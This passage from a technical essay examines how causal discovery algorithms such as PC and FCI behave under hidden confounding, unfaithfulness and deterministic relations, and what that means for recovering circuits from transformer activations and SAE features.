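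FCI (fast causal inference) avoids this mistake, because it allows for hidden common causes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proposed it alongside PC in 1993, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). FCI represents its conclusions with an ancestral graph, which describes the measured variables without drawing the hidden ones. This keeps the search finite, since there is no limit to how many hidden variables one could add. The marks at the ends of each edge have specific meanings:

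| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, perhaps indirectly |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and a hidden variable affects both |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may cause Y, or a hidden variable may affect both |
| X o–o Y | The data do not settle either end |

For the three recorded variables, FCI returns W o→ X ←o Y. This correctly rules out X as a cause of Y but leaves open whether Y causes X. If we also record V, an independent cause of Y, we find that V and X are uncorrelated, which rules out Y as a cause of X by the same reasoning. FCI then returns X ↔ Y, which reveals that a hidden cause exists.

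FCI can also sometimes establish a cause without assuming sufficiency. In the four-variable example from the previous section (A → C ← B, C → D), it returns A o→ C ←o B and C → D. The arrows into C are now less certain, because hidden causes could explain A's and B's correlations with C, but C → D is unchanged. If C and D shared a hidden cause, C would be a collider on the path from A to D through that cause, and A and D would be dependent given C. But their partial correlation given C is zero, so the data show that C causes D and that no hidden variable affects both.

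Jiji Zhang proved in 2008 that FCI, with some additional rules, finds everything about the causal structure that conditional independences can determine. This may be very little. If every variable depends on every other whatever we condition on, every edge has a circle at both ends.

### Feedback

Acyclicity means that no variable affects itself through a loop. This gives the variables a causal order, so we can calculate their values one at a time. The assumption is safe for the activations within a single pass of a network, but often a bad one for economies and living things.

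Suppose X and Y affect each other, and each also has an outside cause:

$$X := A + 0.5Y + N_X, \quad Y := B + 0.5X + N_Y.$$

A affects Y only through X, so in an acyclic graph we would expect A and Y to be independent given X and perhaps B. Here Y is also a cause of X, so conditioning on X creates a dependence between A and Y. No conditioning set separates them, and PC draws a false arrow from A to Y. It draws a false arrow from B to X for the same reason. It also leaves the edge between X and Y undirected, which implies that only one of them affects the other, although each affects the other.

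Zhang and Spirtes note that constraint-based algorithms also exist for graphs that may contain cycles, dating back to Richardson's 1996 work, but these assume there are no hidden common causes.

### Selected samples

The algorithms also assume that a case's chance of entering the sample doesn't depend on the variables under study. If it does, selection is a common effect of those variables, and the researcher has conditioned on it. Suppose A and B are independent and each is on half the time, but we record only cases where at least one of them is on. Then B is on in half of the recorded cases with A on, and in all of those with A off. PC adds an edge between A and B, and a larger sample selected in the same way would make the edge seem more certain.

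FCI can also allow for selection. In ancestral graphs, an edge drawn as a plain line, with no marks at its ends, represents an association that selection produces. But if a researcher knows how the sample was selected, it is usually better to record an unselected sample.

### Faithfulness and effects that cancel

The Markov condition specifies which independences a graph implies. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no others. Without it, we could not infer from a zero correlation which arrows are missing, because two large effects could be cancelling each other out.

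A thermostat shows how this can go wrong. Let A be how cold it is outside, B the heater's output and C the temperature indoors, each measured relative to its average:

$$A := N_A, \quad B := A + N_B, \quad C := B - A + N_C,$$

where the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Cold weather lowers the indoor temperature directly and raises it by the same amount through the heater. Substituting the second equation into the third gives $C = N_B + N_C$, so A has disappeared.

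| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third variable | What PC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.707 | 0.816 | Keeps the edge |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.707 | Keeps the edge |
| A and C | 0 | −0.577 | Deletes the edge |

PC deletes the edge A – C in its first round, when it conditions on nothing. B wasn't needed to separate A and C, so PC makes B a collider and returns A → B ← C. This graph omits the true arrow A → C and reverses B → C. Raising the heater's output by one unit raises the indoor temperature by one unit, but according to the graph, the indoor temperature controls the heater and the heater doesn't warm the room.

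Unlimited data would not correct this error. Score-based methods would also select the false graph, because it reproduces the correlations exactly with two arrows, while the true graph has three.

Knowing the order of the variables would solve the problem. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, point out that if we know A comes before B and B before C, we need only three numbers: the correlation of A and B, and the partial correlations of A and C given B and of B and C given A. Here these are 0.707, −0.577 and 0.707, all nonzero, so we recover all three arrows. This is encouraging for neural networks, where the layers provide at least part of the order, though this approach still requires sufficiency.

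The usual defence of faithfulness is a more precise version of Wentworth's reply about camping and swimming. If the arrows A → B, B → C and A → C have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, the effects of A on C cancel only when $c = -ab$. This is a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible strengths, and a surface has no volume, so strengths drawn at random from a smooth distribution land on it with probability zero.

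But thermostats aren't drawn at random, and neither are systems under selection pressure, for which Wentworth made an exception. Engineers design thermostats to keep the indoor temperature independent of the weather, and evolution has given warm-blooded animals similar mechanisms. The defence also covers only exact cancellation, but an approximate cancellation can look exact in a finite sample. If the direct effect of A on C were −0.99 instead of −1, the correlation between them would be 0.007. A test at the 1% level would need about 130,000 samples to have an even chance of detecting it.

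### Weak effects and unsuitable tests

Small correlations don't require cancellation. They also occur when influence passes along a path of weak effects, as in the earlier chain where two effects of size 0.1 left a correlation of only 0.01. The number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so every additional step of 0.1 multiplies it by 100. For an 80% chance of detection at the 1% level, the requirements are roughly as follows:

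| Steps of size 0.1 | Correlation between the ends | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 12 million |

Missing such a correlation can affect stronger edges nearby. Take the chain A → C → B with two steps of 0.1 and 10,000 samples. PC will almost certainly detect both steps, but it will miss the correlation between A and B about 94% of the time. When that happens, it treats A and B as independent without conditioning on C, makes C a collider, and returns A → C ← B, with the arrow between C and B reversed.

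More samples solve that problem, but they can't help if the test looks for the wrong kind of dependence. Suppose C is a standard Gaussian variable and

$$A := C^2 + N_A, \quad B := C^2 + N_B.$$

Positive and negative values of C have the same effect, so C has zero correlation with both A and B. A and B correlate at 0.67, and the partial correlation given C is also 0.67. PC with correlation tests would therefore delete the two true edges and keep the false one between A and B. The dice example has a similar problem, because the sum and the difference are uncorrelated but not independent. More flexible tests can detect curved relationships, but generally need more data and computation.

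Tests also usually assume that the samples are independent. Two unrelated random walks can easily correlate at 0.8 over a long recording, because each point is close to the one before it. A million such points contain far less information than a million independent observations.

### How often near-violations occur

In practice, algorithms need more than faithfulness because small correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. Zhang and Spirtes define λ-strong-faithfulness, which requires the partial correlation between two variables given a set of others to exceed a fixed number λ in absolute value, unless the graph implies that the two are independent given that set. This rules out weak arrows as well as near-cancellations.

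Uhler and colleagues measured how often random models violate this condition. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, drew the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1, gave every noise term variance 1, and calculated all the partial correlations. With 10 variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 70% of models violated the condition at λ = 0.001, about 90% at λ = 0.01, and nearly all at λ = 0.1. Denser graphs violated it more often. For comparison, the test in the previous section treated partial correlations below about 0.0026 as zero even with a million samples.

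These figures are less alarming than they look. A single small partial correlation anywhere in the model counts as a violation, so they don't mean that 90% of edges are wrong. Ten variables have 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, which makes 11,520 partial correlations. PC doesn't need all of them, but when Uhler and colleagues counted only those between connected variables, with conditioning sets of limited size, the proportion of violations fell only slightly.

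The shape of the graph makes a big difference. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the share of models that violate the condition, which give the following values for 10 variables:

| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with only one path between any two variables | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single loop (ignoring arrow directions) | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Two variables connected by eight parallel routes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 64% |

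In a tree, a partial correlation can be small only if some arrow on the path is weak or the path is long. Requiring every arrow to have a strength of at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 therefore removed many of the violations in the simulations. In graphs with parallel routes, the same requirement made hardly any difference, because strong effects can cancel as easily as weak ones. This is worrying for any system with many routes between its parts.

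The exact percentages depend on drawing strengths uniformly from −1 to 1. Uhler and colleagues note that drawing more strengths near zero would increase the share of violations, while drawing more near −1 and 1 would reduce it. Nobody knows which distribution is realistic in general.

A blogger used an informal simulation to estimate how often one variable causes another without a noticeable correlation. He generated random linear models with 4 to 16 variables, included each possible causal arrow with probability one half, and took 20,000 samples from each model. He counted the correlation between a cause and its effect as unnoticeable if it was smaller than the largest correlation between any two causally unrelated variables in the same model. The share of causal relationships with unnoticeable correlations grew with the number of variables, and he guessed, with about 55% confidence, that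 it would eventually approach 100%.

This is weak evidence, mainly because the threshold is too strict. As one reader objected, a common cause that explains 99% of the variance in each of two variables makes them correlate at about 0.99, though neither affects the other. The simulation would then count a real effect with a correlation of 0.9 elsewhere in the model as undetectable. Larger graphs contain more pairs that could raise the threshold, so the share of failures would tend to grow even if the real effects were easy to detect. The simulation does show that ranking pairs by correlation is a bad way to find causes, but PC doesn't rank pairs by correlation.

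### Why no sample size is always enough

If the assumptions hold and the tests are suitable, PC's probability of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This is called pointwise consistency. It isn't enough for choosing a sample size in advance, because the size needed depends on the unknown model. Uniform consistency is the stronger property that the worst-case probability of error, over all allowed models, shrinks to zero. With it, we could choose a sample size in advance that keeps the risk of error small whichever allowed model is true.

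Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that no method can be uniformly consistent under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone. The result excludes methods that always answer "no conclusion". Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, summarize it by stating that no uniformly consistent estimator of Markov equivalence classes exists. In an earlier paper, Zhang and Spirtes specify that the result applies when the time order is unknown or hidden confounders may be present.

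The reason is that a faithful model can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. We can see this in the four-variable example, which has the same graph as Zhang and Spirtes's illustration. In the original model, $C := A + B + N_C$ and $D := C + N_D$, so raising C by one unit raises D by one unit. Here is a rival in which C has no effect on D:

$$D := A + B + M_D, \quad C := 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.5D + M_C,$$

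where $M_D$ has variance 2 and $M_C$ has variance 0.5. It produces exactly the same Gaussian distribution as the original. Faithfulness excludes it, because A and D are independent given C only through a precise balance of its coefficients. But if we change the strengths of A → C and B → C from 0.5 to 0.501, the balance is gone and the rival becomes faithful. The partial correlation of A and D given C is then about −0.0004, and a test at the 1% level would need around 40 million samples for an even chance of detecting it.

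With fewer samples, PC would usually infer that C causes D, which is wrong in the rival model. For any sample size, we can move the strengths close enough to 0.5 to create a rival model in which PC usually makes this error. A method that did not infer that C causes D would be no better, since it would fail in the original model.

Zhang and Spirtes prove that a stronger assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness, makes standard constraint-based algorithms uniformly consistent without modification, however small λ is. But Uhler and colleagues found that this condition often fails. They also show that for it to hold as the number of samples $n$ grows, the number of variables must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n / \log n}$ for trees with a limited number of neighbours per variable, and more slowly than $\log n$ for graphs with parallel routes.

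A more modest approach is to let the algorithm abstain. Spirtes and Zhang's k-triangle-faithfulness is a weaker assumption than strong faithfulness, but their method leaves some questions undecided. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) generalizes the assumption to any smooth distribution and describes an algorithm that estimates some causal effects and returns "can't tell" for the others. This output is probably more useful than a complete graph to a researcher who can also intervene, because it shows which edges need an experiment.

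## Why a trained network is an unusual case

Statisticians developed causal discovery methods for fields such as biology and economics, where data are scarce and the order of events is often unclear. A trained network is easier to study because data are plentiful and the order of its computations is known. But it violates some of the methods' assumptions more severely than most datasets from those fields do, mainly because its activations have no noise of their own.

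### A known order of computation

Each layer of a network runs after the one before it, so arrows can only point from earlier layers to later ones. This removes the ambiguity between Markov equivalent graphs. For example, suppose A, C and B form a chain or a fork with C in the middle. If the network computes A first, then C, then B, the graph must be A → C → B.

The search also becomes much simpler. For each variable Y and each earlier variable X, we test whether X still helps predict Y once we know all the other variables that come before Y, and draw X → Y if it does. With 100 variables, this takes only 4,950 tests. If causal sufficiency holds and no variable is an exact function of the others, the result is a single graph instead of an equivalence class.

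Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, build this order into their method, which predicts each activation from earlier ones with an ℓ1-penalized linear regression and fixes the weight of every backward arrow at zero. They point out that this avoids the problem Reisach and colleagues found in NOTEARS, because the method never has to infer the order from the variables' scales.

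The causal order in a network is the order of computation, which may differ from the order of events in the world. In the language model GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found a path from a layer 8 feature for eating to a layer 9 feature for hunger or thirst. They describe such paths as appearing anti-causal, because people usually feel hungry before they eat. But a model can infer hunger from a mention of food, so the path may well describe the model's computation correctly.

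### Clean recordings and plenty of data

Researchers can read every activation without measurement error, which matters because conditioning on a badly measured variable only partly blocks a path. In the chain A → C → B, where A has variance 1 and each step adds noise of variance 1, the partial correlation of A and B given C is 0. If the recording of C contains an error of variance 1, the partial correlation rises to 0.32, and the PC algorithm adds a false edge between A and B. SAE features reintroduce some of this error, because an SAE reconstructs the activations only approximately.

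Samples are also nearly unlimited. The Anthropic study of interference weights, for example, averaged over hundreds of millions of tokens. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples would, but researchers can always run the network on more texts.

Finally, the architecture rules out many edges. In a typical language model, later positions in the text cannot affect earlier ones, and information moves between positions only through attention. The SAEs that Yin and colleagues used for GPT-2 small have 32,768 features in each of 12 layers, or about 77 billion pairs of features. About 71 billion of these pairs span two layers, so an edge could only run from the earlier layer to the later one. The rest are within a single layer, where features can't affect each other directly.

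### Graphs from the weights alone

If the weights rule out some edges, they may also identify the real ones. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) built graphs for the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B from the weights of its SAEs, without recorded activations.

Laptev and colleagues take a feature at a layer's output and look for the feature with the most similar direction at each of three earlier points: the layer's input, the output of its attention heads, and the output of its MLP (the part of the layer that processes each position separately). They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the layer's input contains a good match, the feature probably existed already. If only the attention or MLP output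 contains one, the layer probably created the feature. Repeating this for each layer gives a graph of the feature's history.

They tested these links by intervention, removing the matched feature on real text and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match worked much better than removing a random one of the top five. This is decent evidence that the similarities are informative, but the test is fairly easy to pass. If two features have nearly the same direction and the layer passes its input along, subtracting the earlier one almost automatically reduces the later one.

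Similarity of direction is also better at finding features that persist than features that produce something new. For example, "say _D" can drive "say DAG" even if their directions have little in common. The method needs no new data, but it still relies on data because the SAEs learned their directions from recorded activations. The earlier finding that the model's weights alone are an unreliable guide to which connections matter therefore still applies.

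### Activations have no noise of their own

Most causal discovery methods assume that each variable has its own source of variation. In a network, all the variation comes from the input. Let u be some property that differs between texts, and suppose the network copies it twice:

$$a := u, \quad b := a, \quad c := b.$$

The true graph is a → b → c. All three variables are always equal, so every correlation is 1, and the partial correlation of a and c given b is undefined:

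$$r_{ac \cdot b} = \frac{1 - 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{(1 - 1^2)(1 - 1^2)}} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

Regression doesn't help either. The equation

$$c = \theta a + (1 - \theta) b$$

fits perfectly for every value of θ. An ℓ1 penalty doesn't single out the true value, because $|\theta| + |1 - \theta|$ equals 1 for every θ between 0 and 1.

| θ | Equation for c | Prediction error | ℓ1 penalty | Change in c if we raise b by 1 and hold a fixed |
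|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5a + 1.5b | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 (true) | b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5a + 0.5b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5a − 0.5b | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

The penalty excludes the first and last rows, but the remaining models still differ on whether b affects c at all. If the variables have different scales, the penalty can favour the wrong model. Suppose b is half of a, and c copies b. Predicting c from b requires a coefficient of 1, while predicting it from a requires only 0.5, so the penalty favours predicting c from a. Rescaling the variables to equal variance restores the tie.

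Knowing the order narrows the possible graphs but does not identify the true one. Of the 25 graphs on three variables, the six chains and three forks can produce these data with only two arrows. The order a, b, c eliminates seven of these nine, leaving the true chain and the fork b ← a → c, which correspond to θ = 0 and θ = 1.

Independence tests that can handle exact relationships lead to a different error. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X, while Z has noise. Once we know X, Y is constant and can't help predict Z. Y and Z are therefore independent given X, and PC deletes the true edge between them. PC also deletes the edge between X and Z, because X and Z are independent given Y. This leaves Z with no edges, however strongly it depends on Y.

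Methods that treat the layers as a time series have the same problem. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, a methods page, proposes measuring how much information an earlier component X gives about a later component Y beyond what Y's other possible causes already give:

$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y; X \mid \text{Pa}(Y) \setminus X).$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information and $\text{Pa}(Y)$ is the set of all components that could influence Y. In the copying example, a and b each add no information about c once we know the other. The measure is zero for both, which suggests that c has no causes.

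Causes are easier to identify when the steps are nonlinear and we can make assumptions about their form. Suppose b := max(0, a) and c := 2b, and a takes both positive and negative values. A linear regression of c on a and b then correctly attributes c to b alone, because c is a linear function of b but not of a. However, c = 2 max(0, a) fits equally well, so the regression finds the true cause only because we assumed that direct effects are linear.

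### What methods for deterministic relations can recover

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, show that searching for the graph with the fewest arrows can sometimes succeed where PC fails. For example, let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be independent, and let

$$V_3 := V_1 + V_2, \quad V_4 := V_3 + N_4.$$

We could explain $V_4$ with one arrow from $V_3$ or with two arrows, from $V_1$ and $V_2$. The smaller graph is correct. But if $V_4$ depended on both $V_1$ and $V_3$, any two of $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ would explain it equally well, and we couldn't identify the correct pair by counting arrows.

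Li and colleagues turn this into a general condition on clusters, which are minimal sets of variables linked by an exact relation. A variable outside a cluster of $n$ variables can have at most $n-2$ direct causes in it. In the example, the cluster has three variables, so $V_4$ can have at most one direct cause among them. Two copies of a variable form a cluster of size two, so a variable outside it can have no direct causes in it. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only edges with at least one end outside the clusters, and only up to Markov equivalence.

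Li and colleagues analyzed US census data that include people's annual income and an adjusted version of it, which is the same number multiplied by a constant. The PC algorithm connected the two incomes to each other but to nothing else, as if income were unrelated to age, sex and occupation. Their proposed method, DGES, linked income to all three, but it attached occupation to one version of income and age and sex to the other. Nothing in the data could justify that division, since the two versions contain the same information.

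If we recorded a whole network, including its input, every activation would belong to some exact relation, so the guarantee would cover none of the edges.

Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, take a different approach, which suits networks better in one respect. They study linear models in which a few independent sources can drive many variables. If the sources are not Gaussian, a technique called independent component analysis can estimate how much of each source every variable contains. Suppose there are two sources and three variables:

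$$x_1 := s_1, \quad x_2 := s_2, \quad x_3 := x_1 + x_2.$$

The third variable, $x_3$, has no noise of its own but contains both sources, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ contain one each. So $x_1$ and $x_2$ are possible causes of $x_3$, and $x_3$ cannot be a cause of either. Yang and colleagues prove exactly when this kind of reasoning recovers the whole graph. One condition is that a source found in only one of the possible causes must not also reach the effect directly. If $s_1$ also reached $x_3$ by an unrecorded route, we would mistake that route for an arrow from $x_1$.

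They also assume that every effect contains at least one source that its direct cause lacks. The copying example violates this, because a, b and c all contain only u. So their method can recover how a network combines information from different sources, but not which of several copies it uses.

The sources also have to be independent. Words in real text predict each other, as "Digital" predicts "Analytics", so treating each word as a source would violate this requirement.

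Researchers could avoid exact determinism by recording only some of the activations, so that the rest act as noise. But the unrecorded activations depend on the same text and often feed several recorded variables, so the noise terms would not be independent. Recording more variables reduces hidden confounding but brings the data closer to determinism, and there may be no set of variables that avoids both problems.

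### Copying in the residual stream

The copying example would matter less if networks rarely copied information, but transformers do so by design. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position that every layer reads and adds to. In equations adapted from *MoRFI* (2026), layer ℓ updates the stream $h$ in two steps:

$$m^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})),$$

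$$h^{\ell} = m^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(m^{\ell})),$$

where LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard size. Each step keeps the old stream and adds something to it. If neither step adds anything along a particular direction, the value in that direction passes through the layer unchanged.

Features behave much as this predicts. Laptev and colleagues found that most features in Gemma's later layers came from the layer before, and that fewer new ones appeared after layer 18. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues followed a feature for words ending in "-self" through five consecutive layers. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that SAEs trained separately on different layers of Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B relearn information that a linear function of an earlier layer can already predict.

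The architecture resolves the ambiguity in one case, when a, b and c are values in the residual stream after three successive layers. Then a can reach c only through b, so θ = 0. But this tells us only that each layer reads the output of the one before. In most circuits, the variables are the outputs of individual attention heads or MLPs, and the architecture doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Those outputs stay in the stream, so a head in layer 9 could read the output of a head in layer 2 directly, or read a copy of it written by a head in layer 5.

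Most copies are probably inexact, so the problem is solvable in principle. Suppose a has variance 1, b is a plus a small independent difference, and c is b plus noise of variance 1. To show that b affects c, we have to detect the partial correlation between b and c given a, which roughly equals the standard deviation of the difference. If that standard deviation is 0.001, we need about 12 million samples, as many as for the chain of three weak effects in the previous section.

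This is feasible for a network, but the calculation assumes that the difference is a real signal that c also receives. If b is really an exact copy and the difference is an SAE's reconstruction error, c won't depend on it. Then a will predict c even when we know the recorded b, and b won't improve the prediction once we know a. We would wrongly conclude that a affects c directly. The most accurately recorded copy will tend to look like the cause.

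*ReSAE* suggests a possible remedy, which is to subtract whatever a linear function of an earlier layer can predict and train SAEs only on the remainder. This reduced the redundancy between layers and improved several measures of how well interventions work. For causal discovery, it would remove many copies, but also genuine linear effects. If c is a linear function of an activation in the earlier layer, the subtraction removes c entirely.

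### The input as a common cause

Every activation depends on the input, so any regularity in the text can make two features correlate. Yin and colleagues found an edge in GPT-2 small from a layer 11 feature for hunger or thirst to a layer 12 feature for "-self". They call this correlation spurious and think it probably arose because the two concepts often occur in the same sentence.

They averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence before running the regression, which makes such edges more likely. If a sentence contains both "hungry" and "himself", the averages of the features for both words rise, even if the model processes the words separately. Recording each position separately would avoid this problem, but features would still correlate wherever attention combines information about words that occur together.

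An edge may still be real even if its two concepts often appear together in the recorded sentences. A model that predicts the next word has a reason to connect concepts that often appear together in its training text. The correlation could come from the recorded sentences, from a connection the model learned from similar ones, or from both. Yin and colleagues would have to change one feature and measure the other to find out.

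Conditioning on the text would block every path that runs through it, but it would also make every activation constant. So researchers can condition only on some properties of the text, such as its topic, and hope they have chosen the ones that matter. Yin and colleagues accept that causal sufficiency holds only approximately in language models. They describe their result as a summary of the strongest dependencies among the recorded components, and don't claim to recover a complete causal graph.

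### Features in the same layer

A network computes all the features at a given point in a layer in parallel, so none of them can directly cause another within a single pass. If two of them correlate, the correlation must come from inputs they share or from the way the researcher measured them.

"The same layer" has to mean the same point in the computation. In the equations above, the MLP runs after attention, so a head can affect the MLP in its own layer. It can't in transformers that run the two in parallel. When a model generates text, each new word becomes part of the next input, so a feature in a late layer can affect one in an early layer on the next pass. Treating several passes as one sample would create feedback loops, which PC cannot handle.

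Same-layer pairs could also help us check causal sufficiency without intervening. If two features in one layer remain dependent after we condition on the recorded variables from earlier layers, something we haven't recorded must connect them. The proportion of such pairs would roughly indicate how badly causal sufficiency fails. A low proportion would be less informative, because near-determinism can also make dependences disappear.

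The SAE itself can create dependences between features. Some SAEs keep only the k strongest features on each input and set the others to zero. A strong feature can then cause a weaker one to be set to zero, making the two correlate negatively even if they are independent in the network.

### Cancellation produced by training

Exact cancellation may be unlikely in general, but Wentworth noted that we should sometimes expect in advance that parameters will take values that make the causal structure ambiguous. He gave agentic systems under selection pressure as a central example. This exception could apply to trained networks, because training is a form of selection that adjusts the weights towards values that reduce the error. If cancelling an effect reduces the error, training can make the cancellation quite precise.

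Transformers also offer many opportunities for effects to cancel. Information can pass through each attention or MLP step, or skip that step by staying in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 24 such steps, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes from its input to its output. Uhler and colleagues found that parallel routes make near-cancellations common even when the effects have random strengths.

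Erasure is one plausible form of cancellation. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per position, far fewer than the 32,768 features in its SAEs, so a model might benefit from removing information it no longer needs. Suppose a head writes A along one direction of the stream, and a later MLP writes M := −A along the same direction. The stream then contains A + M = 0 in that direction, and nothing later correlates with A.

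In the thermostat example, knowing the order of the variables was enough to recover the graph, because the heater's output varied for reasons other than the weather. If the MLP erases A exactly, M has no variation of its own, so we can't hold M fixed while A varies, and the partial correlations are undefined. If the erasure is slightly inexact, we can recover both effects, but we may need a very large sample.

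Some compensation is automatic because LayerNorm keeps the overall size of its output fixed. When one component of the residual stream grows, the others shrink after rescaling. This can create weak negative dependences between otherwise unrelated features.

Existing measurements show suppression and self-repair, not exact cancellation. Macar and colleagues found suppressing features in Gemma, and researchers have also found backup heads, but neither finding shows how often effects cancel on ordinary text. If backup heads responded to ordinary variation as they do to ablation, they would often hide only part of the effect. If a third of the effect remained, as in the earlier example of a backup head, detecting a weak correlation would take about nine times as many samples, which researchers can usually collect.

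## Choosing which variables to measure

Causal discovery algorithms take their variables as given. The PC algorithm, for example, takes a table with one column per variable and returns a graph over those columns, whether or not they match anything the network uses. Spirtes warns in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that PC can be reliable with one set of variables and unreliable with another that describes the same system.

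### How two edges become four

Suppose two independent concepts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each drive one feature in a later layer:

$$g_1 := f_1 + N_1, \quad g_2 := f_2 + N_2,$$

where the concepts and the noise terms all have variance 1. The graph has two arrows. Now suppose we record the concepts through two neurons that mix them:

$$n_1 = f_1 + f_2, \quad n_2 = f_1 - f_2.$$

No information is lost, because $f_1$ is half the sum of the neurons and $f_2$ is half their difference. Substituting these gives

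$$g_1 = \tfrac12 n_1 + \tfrac12 n_2 + N_1, \quad g_2 = \tfrac12 n_1 - \tfrac12 n_2 + N_2.$$

Each neuron now affects both later features, so the graph has four arrows. It correctly predicts that raising $n_1$ by 1 while holding $n_2$ fixed raises $g_1$ and $g_2$ by ½ each. But this intervention also raises both concepts by ½, so we learn little about either one from it. As Spirtes points out, badly chosen variables cause problems for experiments as well as for observation.

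PC also fails to orient the edges here. The effect of $n_1$ adds ½ to the covariance of $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the effect of $n_2$ adds −½, so the two cancel exactly and violate faithfulness. PC finds all four edges, but its collider rule directs each of them both ways. Knowing that the neurons come first resolves the conflict. If $f_1$ had variance 4 instead of 1, the neurons would also correlate at 0.6, although neither affects the other.

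Choosing the variables that give the fewest arrows can also fail to recover the original concepts. Suppose we also mix the later features, recording $m_1 = g_1 + g_2$ and $m_2 = g_1 - g_2$. Then $m_1$ is $n_1$ plus noise and $m_2$ is $n_2$ plus noise, so the graph has two arrows, the same number as the original. If everything is Gaussian, the new noise terms are also independent, and the data give no reason to prefer the original concepts. Non-Gaussian concepts could be identified from the data, but only if they are independent, and concepts in real text often aren't.

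Mixing does more damage when it also loses information. *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, by Casini, Moneta and Capasso, gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of HDL and LDL cholesterol. In the example, HDL and LDL are independent, and each causes a different disease. The diseases are independent overall but dependent given total cholesterol, so PC outputs a graph in which both diseases cause total cholesterol.

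We would get the same pattern by recording $n_1$ without $n_2$. The correlation between $g_1$ and $g_2$ is 0, but their partial correlation given $n_1$ is −1/3. The order of the layers rules out arrows back to $n_1$. However, if $g_2$ is in a later layer than $g_1$, we would draw a false arrow from $g_1$ to $g_2$.

Casini and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes detect such a variable by splitting the data into independent sources. A real common effect of the two diseases would normally have some variation of its own, but all the variation in total cholesterol comes from HDL and LDL, each of which also affects one of the diseases. This test is harder to use on a network, where no activation has variation of its own.

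### Comparing the candidates

Researchers can choose among several kinds of variable. The numbers in this table are for GPT-2 small.

| Variable | How mixed it is | Number | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (single units of the residual stream) | Usually very mixed | 768 per layer | Nothing |
| Attention heads | One head may do several jobs | 12 per layer | Whatever the MLPs add |
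| Directions for chosen concepts | Depends on the examples used to find them | Usually a handful | Almost everything else |
| SAE features | Less mixed, but may split a concept | 3,072 to 32,768 per layer | About 14% of the variance, leaving aside one dominant direction |

Attention heads are few enough for almost any causal discovery algorithm to handle, but each outputs a list of numbers, which a researcher has to summarize before computing a correlation. Directions in activation space are easier to interpret, but Joshi and colleagues caution that some concepts occupy a subspace of several dimensions, so probes trained on different datasets find different directions for the same concept. If a model represents a concept as a position on a circle, recording only the horizontal coordinate leaves the vertical one as a possible hidden cause.

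SAE features are a compromise, since they are numerous and don't always match the concepts a researcher has in mind. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues note in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that an SAE might represent "Einstein" as a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An effect of the concept "Einstein" would then appear as arrows from three features, each of which is also active for many other people.

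### What SAE features leave out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct still reaches later layers. If it affects two later features, it is a hidden common cause of both. For example, if two features each get 14% of their variance from the same unrecorded source and share nothing else, they correlate at 0.14. With 1,000 samples, that is enough for PC to draw a false edge between them. This is close to a worst case, because the missing part probably has many components, and the two features may depend on different ones.

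*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that variance explained, the usual measure of how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations, can hide most of the error. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, which early layers write and later attention heads use. In the middle layers of the models tested, these put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it does badly on everything else. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across models, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

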